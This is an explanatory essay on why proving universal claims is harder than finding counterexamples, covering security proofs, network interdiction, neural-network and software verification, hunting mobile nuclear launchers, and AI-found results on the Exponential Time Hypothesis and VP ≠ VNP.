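Suppose a harbour's control software reads messages from arriving ships, and an attacker wants a message that crashes it. Such a message is a short proof that the software can be crashed, because anyone can send it and watch what happens. The defender wants to know that no message crashes the software. A million harmless messages don't prove this, since the next one could crash it.

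The attacker's question is in NP if a proposed attack is quick to check. The defender's question is in co-NP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose "no" answers have a short proof. Most specialists expect NP and co-NP to differ. If they do, some secure systems have no short proof of any kind that they are secure.

Exactly one of the statements "some attack works" and "no attack works" is true, so an algorithm that can always decide one can also decide the other. A complete search therefore takes equally long for both sides, but an incomplete search is much more useful to the attacker. Suppose a program has a million paths, of which 100 contain a flaw. An attacker who examines a random 1% of the paths has a 63% chance of finding at least one flaw, while a defender who examines a random 99% has the same chance of missing at least one.

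### A supply line with five links

A defender who can still change the system faces a different question, which is whether some defence survives every attack. Suppose a depot supplies a port through a junction. A road and a railway connect the depot to the junction, and a road, a railway and a canal connect the junction to the port. The defender reinforces one link so that no one can cut it. The attacker sees this and cuts any two of the other four. Supplies get through if at least one link survives on each leg.

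| Link the defender reinforces | Pairs the attacker can cut | Pairs that stop the supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Depot road | 6 | none |
| Depot railway | 6 | none |
| Port road | 6 | depot road and depot railway |
| Port railway | 6 | depot road and depot railway |
| Port canal | 6 | depot road and depot railway |

One pair of cuts is enough to show that reinforcing the canal fails, but the defender has to rule out all six pairs to show that reinforcing the depot road works. Finding a defence that works may mean checking six pairs of cuts for each of the five links the defender could reinforce. With 100 links, of which the defender reinforces ten and the attacker cuts ten, there are about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ defences and $5.7 \times 10^{12}$ attacks on each, or about $10^{26}$ combinations.

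The defender can often rule out every attack without listing them all. In the example, one link on the first leg can't be cut and the second leg has three links, so two cuts can't close either leg. Karl Menger's theorem of 1927 extends this reasoning to any network. Ten cuts can't stop the supplies if and only if there are eleven routes, no two of which share an unreinforced link. Fast algorithms find either the eleven routes or ten cuts that stop the supplies. It is therefore easy to check whether a given defence of a supply line withstands every attack, so the defender's whole problem is in NP.

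### The second level of the polynomial hierarchy

This changes if using the network is itself a hard problem. Suppose a lorry has to leave the depot, visit every village exactly once and return. Deciding whether the roads allow such a round trip is NP-complete. Now suppose an attacker can close only some of the roads and wants to know whether some set of closures would block every possible round trip. Even with the right list of closures, the attacker has no quick way to prove that the attack works, because that is a claim about every round trip.

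Questions of this form belong to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which Larry Stockmeyer introduced in 1976. A problem is in the second level, written $\Sigma_2^p$, if its "yes" answers have the form

$$\exists x \; \forall y \;\; R(x,y),$$

which reads "there is an $x$ such that for every $y$, the condition $R$ holds". Here $x$ and $y$ must have polynomial length, and $R$ must be quick to check. In the lorry example, $x$ is a set of closures that the attacker can afford, $y$ is a list of roads, and $R$ is the condition that $y$ either isn't a round trip or uses a closed road. NP is the first level, with only "there is an $x$". The third level adds another "there is" at the end. If the number of alternations can grow with the input, as it does in Hex, the problem can be as hard as any in PSPACE. Most specialists believe that each level contains problems outside the one below,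 but no one has proved it, and if P equals NP then every level is equal to P.

In an interdiction problem, one side damages a system before the other uses it. Grüne and Wulf's *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy for many natural Problems* (2023) proves that the lorry problem is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete if each road has its own closing price. The paper's method covers 25 classic NP-complete problems at once and yields more than 70 complete problems in the second and third levels of the polynomial hierarchy. It works because many standard reductions preserve the parts of a solution as well as the yes-or-no answer. If each road in one problem corresponds to particular parts of a solution in another, then blocking the road corresponds to blocking those parts, and the hardness carries over.

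*Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy and PSPACE for many natural problems* (Grüne, Johannes and colleagues, 2026) adds a defender who moves first. The defender protects some roads, the attacker closes some of the others, and the defender then looks for a round trip on the roads still open. This game is complete for the third level of the polynomial hierarchy, and it becomes PSPACE-complete if the number of rounds of protecting and closing is part of the input.

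Interdiction, which means closing parts of a network to hinder its users, can be hard even when the users' own problem is easy. Finding a shortest route is in P, and so is finding the single road whose closure lengthens that route most, but choosing the best set of several roads to close is NP-hard.

A problem's level in the polynomial hierarchy matters in practice because many planners rely on solvers for integer programs, which are optimisation problems with whole-number unknowns. Grüne and Wulf explain that if NP differs from $\Sigma_2^p$, no integer program of polynomial size can express a $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problem. They mention a voting theory challenge from 2016 that was still unsolved when they wrote, although its input was very small. Even so, a particular town's road network may be easy to analyse.

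### Proving a property of a neural network

Verifying a neural network means proving a universal claim of the simpler kind, that no input makes a fixed system misbehave. Guy Katz and colleagues showed how hard this can be in a 2017 study of 45 small networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five possible manoeuvres.

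Each network has 300 internal units, which pass on a number if it is positive and output zero otherwise. Once we know which units are "on", the network's output is a linear function of its input, and a linear program can check whether any input with that pattern breaks the rule. But 300 units have $2^{300}$ possible on-off patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a bad input exists is NP-complete for networks of this type.

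The program Reluplex avoids most of the on/off patterns by deciding whether a unit is on or off only when it has to. One rule limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved that 41 of the 45 networks always obey this rule and ran out of time on the other four. It found inputs that broke some other rules.

Later verifiers can handle much larger networks. The program α,β-CROWN, which won the annual competition for such tools every year from 2021 to 2024, calculates bounds on each unit's output for a whole region of inputs. It divides the region or fixes particular units only where those bounds are too loose to settle the question. It has verified image classifiers with millions of parameters, but each proof usually covers only tiny changes to one image, so the next image needs a new proof. Language models present a further obstacle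 because no one has expressed "never gives harmful advice" as a mathematical condition that a verifier could check.

### Testing software and proving it safe

The standard way to look for crashes in software is fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this continuously for open-source projects. Fuzzing can miss whole regions of a program. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* gives the example of Poppler, a library for displaying PDF files. The fuzzer received no feedback from the other libraries Poppler uses, so it never tested many of the paths through them.

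AI models have made searching for software flaws more effective. Anthropic ran several of its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a program, in projects from OSS-Fuzz. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 each produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two least severe of five categories. Claude Mythos Preview produced 595 in the same categories and took complete control of ten fully patched programs. The stronger model therefore found flaws in hundreds of entry points that had withstood the weaker ones. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, but that count can't show how many remain.

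A proof can cover inputs that no one has tried. Suppose the harbour software reads a message one character at a time. To show that it never reads past the end, a programmer can prove that the reading position is within the message at the start, and that each step either keeps it there or stops the program. The position therefore stays within the message for every input, whatever its length.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs of this kind that Claude wrote, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover 239 entry points from OSS-Fuzz. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the researchers turned each existing test into a claim that the program exits normally, without a crash,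 memory error or failed internal check, on every input under 64 megabytes. There are more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ such inputs. The kernel of the proof checker Rocq, a small program that accepts only valid steps, checked the proofs. The work took a few weeks.

*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on the Russian software news site OpenNET, puts the proofs at about 180 million lines in total, with roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. While trying to prove that programs were safe, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

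These guarantees apply to single-threaded programs on a mathematical model of a processor and Linux, with a fixed amount of memory. They cover crashes at the chosen entry points. A program that passes can still give wrong answers, and EconoTimes notes that the libraries may have other bugs. Anthropic also published the claims that Claude failed to prove.

Google DeepMind has proved more ambitious properties. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified the machine code of the library behind the messaging app Signal. One property is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals the current keys can't use them to read earlier messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Those lines define the security properties and describe how the processor behaves, so a mistake in them could leave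 the app insecure even if every step of the proof is valid. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes choosing the right claims and assumptions.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) tests the limits of a correctness proof. Its author fuzzed a verified version of the compression library zlib 105 million times and found no memory errors in the application code. The two bugs that turned up were in parts the proofs did not cover. One was a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language used for both the program and its proofs.

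### Designing a system that can be proved safe

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever misbehave. But a defender who writes the software needs a proof for only that program, and can design it to be easy to reason about.

The company Runtime Verification rewrote a parser, a component that interprets incoming data, from the language C into the safe part of Rust. C lets a program read or write almost any part of its memory by mistake, and safe Rust's rules prevent such errors. The company then proved in Lean that no input could cause undefined behaviour, the kind of error that attackers often exploit. Much of the proof was easy because Rust's rules already guaranteed the result.

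The defender could also redesign the supply line by adding a canal from the depot to the junction. Both legs would then have three links, so no two cuts could stop the supplies even if the defender reinforced nothing. The defender could prove this just by counting the links.

Such designs have drawbacks. The canal costs money, and software that accepts only short, simple messages may lack features its users want. The defender can also choose the design of only the parts it controls, so a proof about the harbour's software doesn't cover a clerk who gives the password to a stranger.

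### When the attacker has to find everything

Sometimes the attacker, rather than the defender, needs a universal claim to be true. A disarming nuclear strike is an attempt to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. Several nuclear powers carry some of their missiles on trucks that move and hide. The attacker has to find every launcher, because the defender may be able to retaliate with a single one that survives.

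Suppose there are 100 launchers and the attacker finds each one with probability 0.95, independently of the others. On average it misses five, and the probability that it finds all 100 is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%.

| Chance of finding each launcher | Chance of finding all 10 | Chance of finding all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

By this arithmetic, a small arsenal is much less secure. The figures also assume that the attack fails if even one launcher survives. If each launcher carries one missile and the attacker's missile defences can reliably stop two, the attacker can miss two of the 100 launchers and still succeed. With a 95% chance of finding each launcher, its chance of success then rises from 0.6% to 12%. If the defences can stop five, it rises to 62%. On the other hand, the table counts a launcher as destroyed once it is found,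 which favours the attacker.

The assumption of independence matters even more. Launchers may use the same radios, follow the same schedules and report to the same headquarters. Suppose the attacker has a 90% chance of breaking into a network that reports every launcher's position, and a 50% chance of finding each launcher if the break-in fails. The chance of finding any given launcher is still 95%, but the chance of finding all 100 is now 90%. Suppose instead that the launchers take turns hiding in tunnels, so that five are always hidden and the other 95 are always visible. Each launcher again has a 95% chance of being found, but the attacker never finds them all.

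An attacker with a 95% chance of finding each launcher could therefore have anywhere from a 0 to a 95% chance of finding all of them. If the launchers share a weakness, such as their network, the attacker needs to find only one flaw, as attackers usually do. To keep its advantage, the defender has to make sure no single discovery exposes the whole force.

### Computation, missing information and deception

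None of these figures depends on a problem being hard to compute. Faster computers won't help an attacker who misses a launcher because no sensor has seen it. Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues in a 2023 book that computational limits matter as well. In a favourable review, *More Data Is Not the Answer*, Lin (2025) divides his argument into two problems, unreliable data and complexity.

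Sensors can be faulty, and an enemy can plant false evidence. To decide which reports to ignore, an analyst needs a theory of which sources are reliable, and Lin points out that the analyst can't derive that theory from the doubtful data alone. Suppose the defender adds 900 decoys that no available sensor can tell apart from the 100 real launchers. The attacker then has to destroy all 1,000 vehicles to be sure of destroying every launcher, however much computing power it has. Launchers can also move. A truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour can end up 30 kilometres away during the half hour that an intercontinental missile is in flight, and the driver may not have chosen a route when the missile was launched.

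The computational problem is to combine many observations into one consistent account before the launchers move. Suppose satellites photograph 100 similar trucks at noon and again at one o'clock. There are about $9 \times 10^{157}$ ways to match the trucks in the two photos, but an algorithm can find the most plausible matching in polynomial time if it scores each pair separately. With a third photo, the score may depend on all three positions of a truck, for example on whether it kept a steady speed. Finding the best matching is then NP-hard in general.

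Lin accepts the complexity argument but notes that it applies to worst cases. A system could work well if the situations commanders meet are easier, or if a nearly optimal picture is good enough. A nearly optimal picture is less useful for a disarming strike, because a system that correctly tracks 95 of 100 launchers still misses five. Missing information and deception are the firmer obstacles, because they would remain even if P equalled NP.

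### The debate over AI and nuclear deterrence

Other analysts expect launchers to become much easier to find. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better sensors and more accurate weapons were making nuclear forces more vulnerable, and used North Korea's mobile missiles as an example. Lin's review quotes similar warnings from Rose Gottemoeller, Paul Bracken and James Johnson. Gottemoeller thinks widespread sensors and big data analysis may together expose mobile missiles and even submarines. Johnson expects AI to make the hunt for mobile launchers faster and cheaper.

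These arguments are mainly about the chance of finding each launcher, so better sensors could prove them right without any advance in complexity theory. Lin objects that the side with the launchers will respond. When radar made bombers visible, air forces flew lower, jammed the signals and dropped strips of reflective material. A defender also knows its own launchers better than its enemy does, and can use simulated attacks to test ways of hiding them. Geist thinks AI would help most with such countermeasures. Karadeniz (2025) considers "fog-of-war machines", AI systems designed to increase an enemy's uncertainty, one of the most inventive ideas in Geist's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*.

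The history of countermeasures supports Lin's objection, but it doesn't guarantee that the hider will keep up. A state with ten launchers and little money for decoys has much less room for error than one with hundreds.

AI could also make nuclear war more likely without making a disarming strike possible. Geist and Andrew Lohn held workshops with nuclear and AI experts for a 2018 RAND study, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, and concluded that the effect of AI may depend at least as much on what rivals believe it can do as on what it can actually do. In *Deterrence under uncertainty*, Geist also argues that AI could greatly affect deterrence even if retaliatory forces stay safe.

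A state that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike has a reason to prepare to launch them sooner, or to let machines make more of the decision. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) argues that the more confident nuclear-armed states are that they could retaliate, the less likely they are to use AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed, though he says it is still early to judge. If he is right, a state that overestimates its rival's ability to find launchers could adopt dangerous automation even though its own launchers are well hidden.

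## How far a claim that a problem is hard can be trusted

Mathematicians have proved that no polynomial-time method can solve chess on boards of every size, so no future discovery will overturn that result. Most other hardness results show that a problem is hard only if a certain assumption is true, and the assumption could be false. One of the best-known assumptions turned out to be false in October 2026.

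The strategic problems from earlier differ in how much their hardness depends on:

| Problem | No polynomial-time method exists if |
|---|---|
| Generalised chess, team planning without communication | no assumption needed |
| Hex, planning without an opponent | P differs from PSPACE |
| Scheduling air marshals | P differs from NP |
| Finding a Nash equilibrium | some problem in PPAD has no polynomial-time method |

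Each assumption implies the ones above it. For example, if P differs from NP, it also differs from PSPACE, which contains NP. The claim that finding an equilibrium is hard is therefore the least secure in the table.

### A proof that needs no assumption

The result about chess starts from Hartmanis and Stearns's time hierarchy theorem, which shows that computers can solve more problems if they have more time. The theorem's proof adds a time limit to Turing's argument about the halting problem.

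No polynomial-time program can do what the following program D does. D reads the text of any other program, of length $n$, and runs that program for up to $2^n$ steps with that same text as input. If the program answers "yes" in that time, D answers "no". Otherwise D answers "yes". If some polynomial-time program Q always gave the same answers as D, we could lengthen Q with useless lines, without changing its answers, until $2^n$ exceeded the number of steps Q needs on its own text. Given that text, D would run Q to the end and give the opposite answer, which is a contradiction.

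Fraenkel and Lichtenstein showed how to rewrite any exponential-time problem, including D's, as a position in generalised chess. A polynomial-time method for generalised chess would therefore also solve D's problem, so no such method can exist. This argument doesn't settle P versus NP, because no one has found a way to rewrite D's problem as 3-SAT without making it exponentially larger.

### What a conditional result contains

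A conditional result combines a reduction, which is a theorem, with an assumption. The theorem here is that a polynomial-time method for scheduling air marshals would give one for 3-SAT. The assumption is that P differs from NP, in which case neither method exists. If P equals NP, the theorem is still true but doesn't imply that scheduling is hard.

Even if P differs from NP, NP-hard problems might still be solvable at practical sizes. A method that took $n^{\log_2 n}$ steps would not be polynomial, but it would need only about $2 \times 10^{13}$ steps for 100 choices, which a laptop could finish in a day. To rule out such methods, researchers make a stronger assumption about 3-SAT than P ≠ NP and track how much each reduction enlarges the instance.

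One example is the problem of routing a lorry through every village once and back to its start, on a map where no roads cross. A reduction turns a 3-SAT instance with $s$ choices and conditions into such a map with up to about $s^2$ villages. Since $N$ is about $s^2$, a method that could solve every map with $N$ villages in $2^{N^{0.4}}$ steps would solve 3-SAT in about $2^{s^{0.8}}$ steps. If we assume that 3-SAT takes longer than this, no such method exists. But a method that took $2^{\sqrt{N}}$ steps would solve 3-SAT in about $2^s$ steps, which is no better than brute force, so the reduction gives no reason to doubt that one exists.

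### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. Under ETH, there is some fixed $c > 0$ such that every method for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case. Researchers could still improve on $1.31^n$, but they could not keep lowering the base towards 1.

The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) concerns k-SAT, in which each condition lists up to $k$ ways to satisfy it. Under SETH, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $k$ for which no method solves k-SAT in $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ steps, so brute force is almost the best possible method when conditions are long enough. SETH implies ETH.

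The main evidence for these hypotheses was that many people had looked for faster methods and failed. In notes from 2024, reproduced in the Computational Complexity post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch gave a further reason to believe that P differs from NP, which is that a fast method for 3-SAT would make every problem in NP easy. He wished he had a comparable reason to believe ETH. In the Computational Complexity post *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Lance Fortnow wrote that no one could be completely confident in assumptions as strong as SETH, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon.

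The 3-SAT algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late October 2026 refuted ETH. According to Anthropic, one of its research models had found the core of its algorithm on 16 October, with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. The Computational Complexity post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm for k-SAT, with any fixed $k$, as a polynomial multiplied by

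$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n \,/\, \sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

The $O$ allows for a constant factor in the exponent. As $n$ grows, $\sqrt{\log n}$ outgrows any fixed multiple of $\log\log n$, so the exponent falls below $cn$ for every $c > 0$. ETH is therefore false, and so is SETH.

Both companies also wrote their proofs in Lean, which let a computer check every step. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH, and Szeider confirmed that the statement it proves is the intended one. By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs. Kintali's version shows only that 3-SAT can be solved in about $2^{\varepsilon n}$ steps for each fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, but that is enough to refute ETH (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*).

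### How the algorithm counts solutions

OpenAI's algorithm counts the solutions of an instance, so it also determines whether any exist. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains the main idea without advanced mathematics.

Counting is much easier if an instance splits into independent parts. Suppose there are 100 choices, and each condition involves only the first 50 or only the last 50. A computer can count the solutions for each half and multiply the results, so it tries $2 \times 2^{50}$ combinations instead of $2^{100}$. At $10^{18}$ combinations a second, this takes about two thousandths of a second instead of 40,000 years. Hard instances don't split like this, because their conditions connect the choices too tightly. The algorithm therefore alters the instance until it does split, and works out the original count from the counts for the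 altered versions.

Dias and Lima's example has three on/off switches, which can be pictured as three boats that each sail or stay in port. At least one of boats 1 and 2 must sail, and so must at least one of boats 2 and 3. Five of the eight combinations meet both conditions. To get this number by arithmetic, write 1 for a boat that sails and 0 for one that stays, and score a condition on boats $a$ and $b$ as $a + b - ab$. The score is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying the two scores for each combination and adding up the eight products gives 5.

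Boat 2 appears in both conditions, so the instance doesn't split. Now replace boat 2 in the second condition with a mixture, $(1-T)$ times boat 2 plus $T$ times boat 3. If boat 3 sails, the second condition scores 1, and three combinations of boats 1 and 2 meet the first condition. If boat 3 stays, the second condition scores $1-T$ when boat 2 sails and 0 when it doesn't. Boat 1 is then free to sail or stay, which contributes $2(1-T)$. The total is

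$$3 + 2(1-T) = 5 - 2T.$$

At $T = 1$ the second condition involves only boat 3, so boats 1 and 2 can be counted separately from it. Boats 1 and 2 have three acceptable combinations and boat 3 has one, which gives $3 \times 1 = 3$ in total. The total falls by 2 each time $T$ increases by 1, so it is 5 for the original instance, at $T = 0$.

In a large instance, the total is a more complicated polynomial in $T$. The algorithm computes the polynomial's value and rates of change at several settings where the instance nearly splits into small groups, then uses them to reconstruct the value at $T = 0$. The rates of change take a lot of computation because the groups separate only at the exact setting. OpenAI's fastest version instead combines small tables of numbers along a network.

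Methods like this are hard to anticipate, which is one reason it is difficult to prove that a problem is hard. A 2025 journal article claimed to prove that satisfiability problems need exponential time. Allender and Williams (2025) replied in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* that the argument made an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms.

### Why nothing changed at practical sizes

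Szeider's threshold of $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses applies to OpenAI's fastest version of the algorithm, which is plain exhaustive search below that size. For the version in the main text of OpenAI's paper, the threshold is $2^{10^{10}}$ variables. For comparison, the observable universe has roughly $10^{80}$ atoms, or about $2^{266}$.

Dias and Lima asked when the proved running time is better than $2^n$. The answer depends on the constant hidden by the $O$:

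| Hidden constant | Choices needed before the general bound beats brute force |
|---|---|
| 2 | $10^{32}$ |
| 3 | $10^{126}$ |
| 5 | $10^{556}$ |
| 10 | $10^{3517}$ |

OpenAI's paper doesn't state the constant. Dias and Lima traced it through the proof for instances with at most a few conditions per choice, and found no guaranteed improvement over brute force unless the number of choices and conditions has more than a billion binary digits. Older $1.31^n$ methods already beat brute force, and even if the constant were 1, the new bound would beat them only above about $10^{76}$ choices.

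*Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (2026) similarly concludes that a faster way to count solutions of 3-SAT probably hasn't significantly reduced the advantage of quantum computers. It could in principle do so, because simulating a quantum computer reduces to counting such solutions.

Two other assumptions were disproved by tiny margins in the same month. They concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The textbook methods take about $n^2$ and $n^3$ steps, and researchers had assumed that no method could lower either exponent. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, presented methods, which Gasarch credits to Anthropic, that take about $n^{1.9992}$ and $n^{2.9995}$ steps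 for whole numbers of moderate size. For a list of a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 reduces the number of steps by less than 2%, even if the new method has no extra overhead.

### What happened to the results that relied on ETH

When an assumption fails, the results that relied on it lose their support, but they may still be true. Fortnow makes this point about the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Whether a particular result still holds depends on whether the algorithm that disproved the assumption also works for the problem in question.

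For some problems it does. Suppose a town wants to place as few guards as possible at junctions so that every road has a guard at one or both ends. This is the vertex cover problem, and ETH implied that it takes exponential time. But vertex cover can be rewritten as 3-SAT without growing too much, so the new algorithm solves it in less than $2^{cn}$ steps for every $c > 0$, once $n$ is large enough, and the claim that it takes exponential time is now false.

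Suppose the guarded junctions must also form a connected network, so that guards can reach each other without passing an unguarded junction. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that a natural way to write this requirement as 3-SAT uses about $n \log n$ choices. The extra factor of $\log n$ is larger than the saving from the new algorithm. ETH no longer supports the claim that the problem takes exponential time, but no one has shown that the claim is false.

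The travelling salesperson problem is in the same position. One way to rewrite it uses a yes-or-no choice for each pairing of a city with a place in the tour, such as "city 7 is the twelfth stop". With 100 cities this makes 10,000 choices, so the new algorithm would have to divide the exponent by about 100 just to match the best direct method, which takes roughly $2^n$ steps for $n$ cities. Fortnow says the algorithm gives nothing new for this problem or for Subset Sum, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. The best method for Subset Sum still takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps. Extending the improvement to every problem in NP would require solving 3-SAT in $2^{n^{o(1)}}$ steps, where the power of $n$ in the exponent shrinks towards zero, and OpenAI's result is nowhere near that.

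Researchers can also look for a weaker assumption that supports nearly the same conclusions. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose using the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. They prove it is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. For example, SH rules out an algorithm that takes $2^{n^{0.99}}$ steps. The new algorithm doesn't contradict SH, because the factor it saves in the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of $n$.

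Most of the old reductions work with SH too, at the cost of a slightly smaller exponent:

| Problem with input size $N$ | Size after rewriting 3-SAT of size $s$ | Steps needed under ETH | Steps needed under SH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring a network with three colours | about $s$ | $2^{cN}$ | more than $2^{N^{0.99}}$ |
| Round trip on a map without crossing roads | about $s^2$ | $2^{c\sqrt{N}}$ | more than $2^{N^{0.49}}$ |
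| Fewest guards to watch a mountain profile | about $s^3$ | $2^{cN^{1/3}}$ | more than $2^{N^{0.33}}$ |

So if SH is true, these problems are still far beyond polynomial time. SH is older than ETH, so no one designed it to fit the new algorithms. But it rests on the same kind of evidence that failed for ETH, and Brunner and colleagues have already suggested weaker hypotheses to use if SH fails too.

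### Hard in the limit, easy at the sizes people need

Hardness in the limit says as little about small instances as the refutation of ETH does. Consider a delivery driver who needs the shortest tour of 20 stops. There are $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible orders, but a method from 1962 avoids comparing them all. For every set of stops and every possible last stop, it records only the shortest route through that set. This takes about $n^2 2^n$ steps, with the following times at a billion steps a second:

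| Stops | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $4.2 \times 10^{8}$ | less than half a second |
| 30 | $9.7 \times 10^{11}$ | 16 minutes |
| 60 | $4.2 \times 10^{21}$ | 130,000 years |

The exponential running time and the problem's NP-hardness don't matter to a driver with 20 stops. With 60 stops, the driver would need either to use a method that exploits the structure of the particular map or to accept a tour that may not be the shortest.

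Even a hardness proof that relies on no unproven assumptions may not set a minimum time for a problem of a particular size. The theorem about generalised chess, for example, sets none for the ordinary board. A claim that a problem is too hard for an AI adviser therefore needs to specify the problem's size and give evidence about how the best methods perform at that size.

### A proof about addition and multiplication

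A month after ETH fell, AI models proved a hardness result that researchers had sought since 1979. It concerns the permanent, a number computed from a square table. For the table

$$\begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{pmatrix}$$

the permanent is $ad + bc$. The more familiar determinant is $ad - bc$. For larger tables, both take one entry from each row without using any column twice, multiply those entries, and add up the products for every way of doing this. The determinant subtracts half of the products, while the permanent adds them all.

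Suppose each row of a matrix is a guard, each column is a site, and an entry is 1 if the guard can work at the site and 0 otherwise. The matrix's permanent is then the number of rosters that give every site its own guard. If two guards can each work at either of two sites, the permanent is $1 + 1 = 2$. Finding one such roster takes polynomial time, but Leslie Valiant proved that counting them all is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

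Valiant also asked how hard the permanent is to compute with an algebraic circuit, which starts with the table's entries and fixed constants and only adds and multiplies. The class VP contains families of polynomials that such circuits can compute with polynomially many operations, provided the number of variables and the degree are also polynomial. The determinant is in VP. VNP contains the polynomials that can be written as sums of exponentially many values of a polynomial in VP, and the permanent is among the hardest of them. If VP differs from VNP, no polynomial-size algebraic circuit can compute the permanent.

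On 23 November 2026, Anthropic published *VP ≠ VNP over every field*, a proof that the two classes differ. An internal research version of Claude wrote the proof, according to Kowal's *Claude zmierzył się z matematycznym problemem sprzed 47 lat* (2026). OpenAI published an independent proof the same day, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*. Fortnow's Computational Complexity post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes Anthropic's proof, which Lean has checked. The proof divides the problem into two cases and settles one of them by diagonalisation, which means building something that differs from every candidate, as D does in the time hierarchy theorem.

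The theorem shows that computing the permanent of an $n \times n$ table takes at least $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$ operations, where $\Omega$ allows for a constant factor in the exponent. This bound grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. If the constant were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, a table with 1,000 rows would take at least about 3 million operations, or three per entry. The best known methods take more than $2^{1000}$ operations for the same table.

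VP ≠ VNP doesn't imply that P differs from NP. An algebraic circuit has to compute the right formula for all numbers, using only addition and multiplication. An ordinary program can examine individual digits, treat different cases differently, and use shortcuts that work only for zeros and ones. The theorem therefore doesn't even show that an ordinary program needs more than polynomial time to count rosters. Fortnow calls it a major step towards proving that problems are hard, but says it doesn't provide a technique for handling the full power of computation.

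The same gap appears in a result about multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices. The Computational Complexity post *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports a proof by OpenAI that any arithmetic circuit for this task needs at least $n^{2.25}/2$ multiplications or divisions, which nearly matches the best known method. No such bound is known for circuits that work with individual bits.

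### Whether a proof about P versus NP is near

Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity on 3 December 2026 that he believes P differs from NP but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, whether by a person or a machine. A proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every neural network of feasible size, whatever its weights. Fortnow thinks researchers don't understand computation well enough to do this and have no good approach to the problem. He compares using language models on the problem with having many cavemen work together to reach the moon.

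A commenter named Patrick replied that AI may soon do hundreds of years' worth of mathematical research in months or even days. Fortnow would then have to be confident that people could not solve the problem in hundreds of years. Patrick's example is the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres. Mathematicians eventually proved it with techniques that did not exist when Kepler proposed it, though someone could once have called it hopeless because a proof has to rule out every possible arrangement.

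The events of 2026 partly support both sides. To refute ETH, the AI models had to find one algorithm, whereas a proof that P differs from NP has to rule out every polynomial-time algorithm. In early October, OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems, and Fortnow observed in the Computational Complexity post *Open No More* (2026) that none of them brought a resolution of P versus NP any closer. Seven weeks later, however, AI models proved VP ≠ VNP, which rules out every algebraic circuit of a certain kind. That weakens the argument that AI models cannot prove universal claims, although ordinary programs are much harder to rule out than algebraic circuits. Fortnow's argument is about which techniques exist today, and Patrick's is about how quickly new ones could appear, which no one can yet measure.

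A proof that P equals NP could also make little practical difference because, as Fortnow notes, the algorithm could be too slow to use. If the fastest method for 3-SAT took $n^{100}$ steps, for example, it would need $10^{100}$ steps for an instance with ten choices, while brute force would need 1,024.

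## How much is lost by accepting less than the best answer

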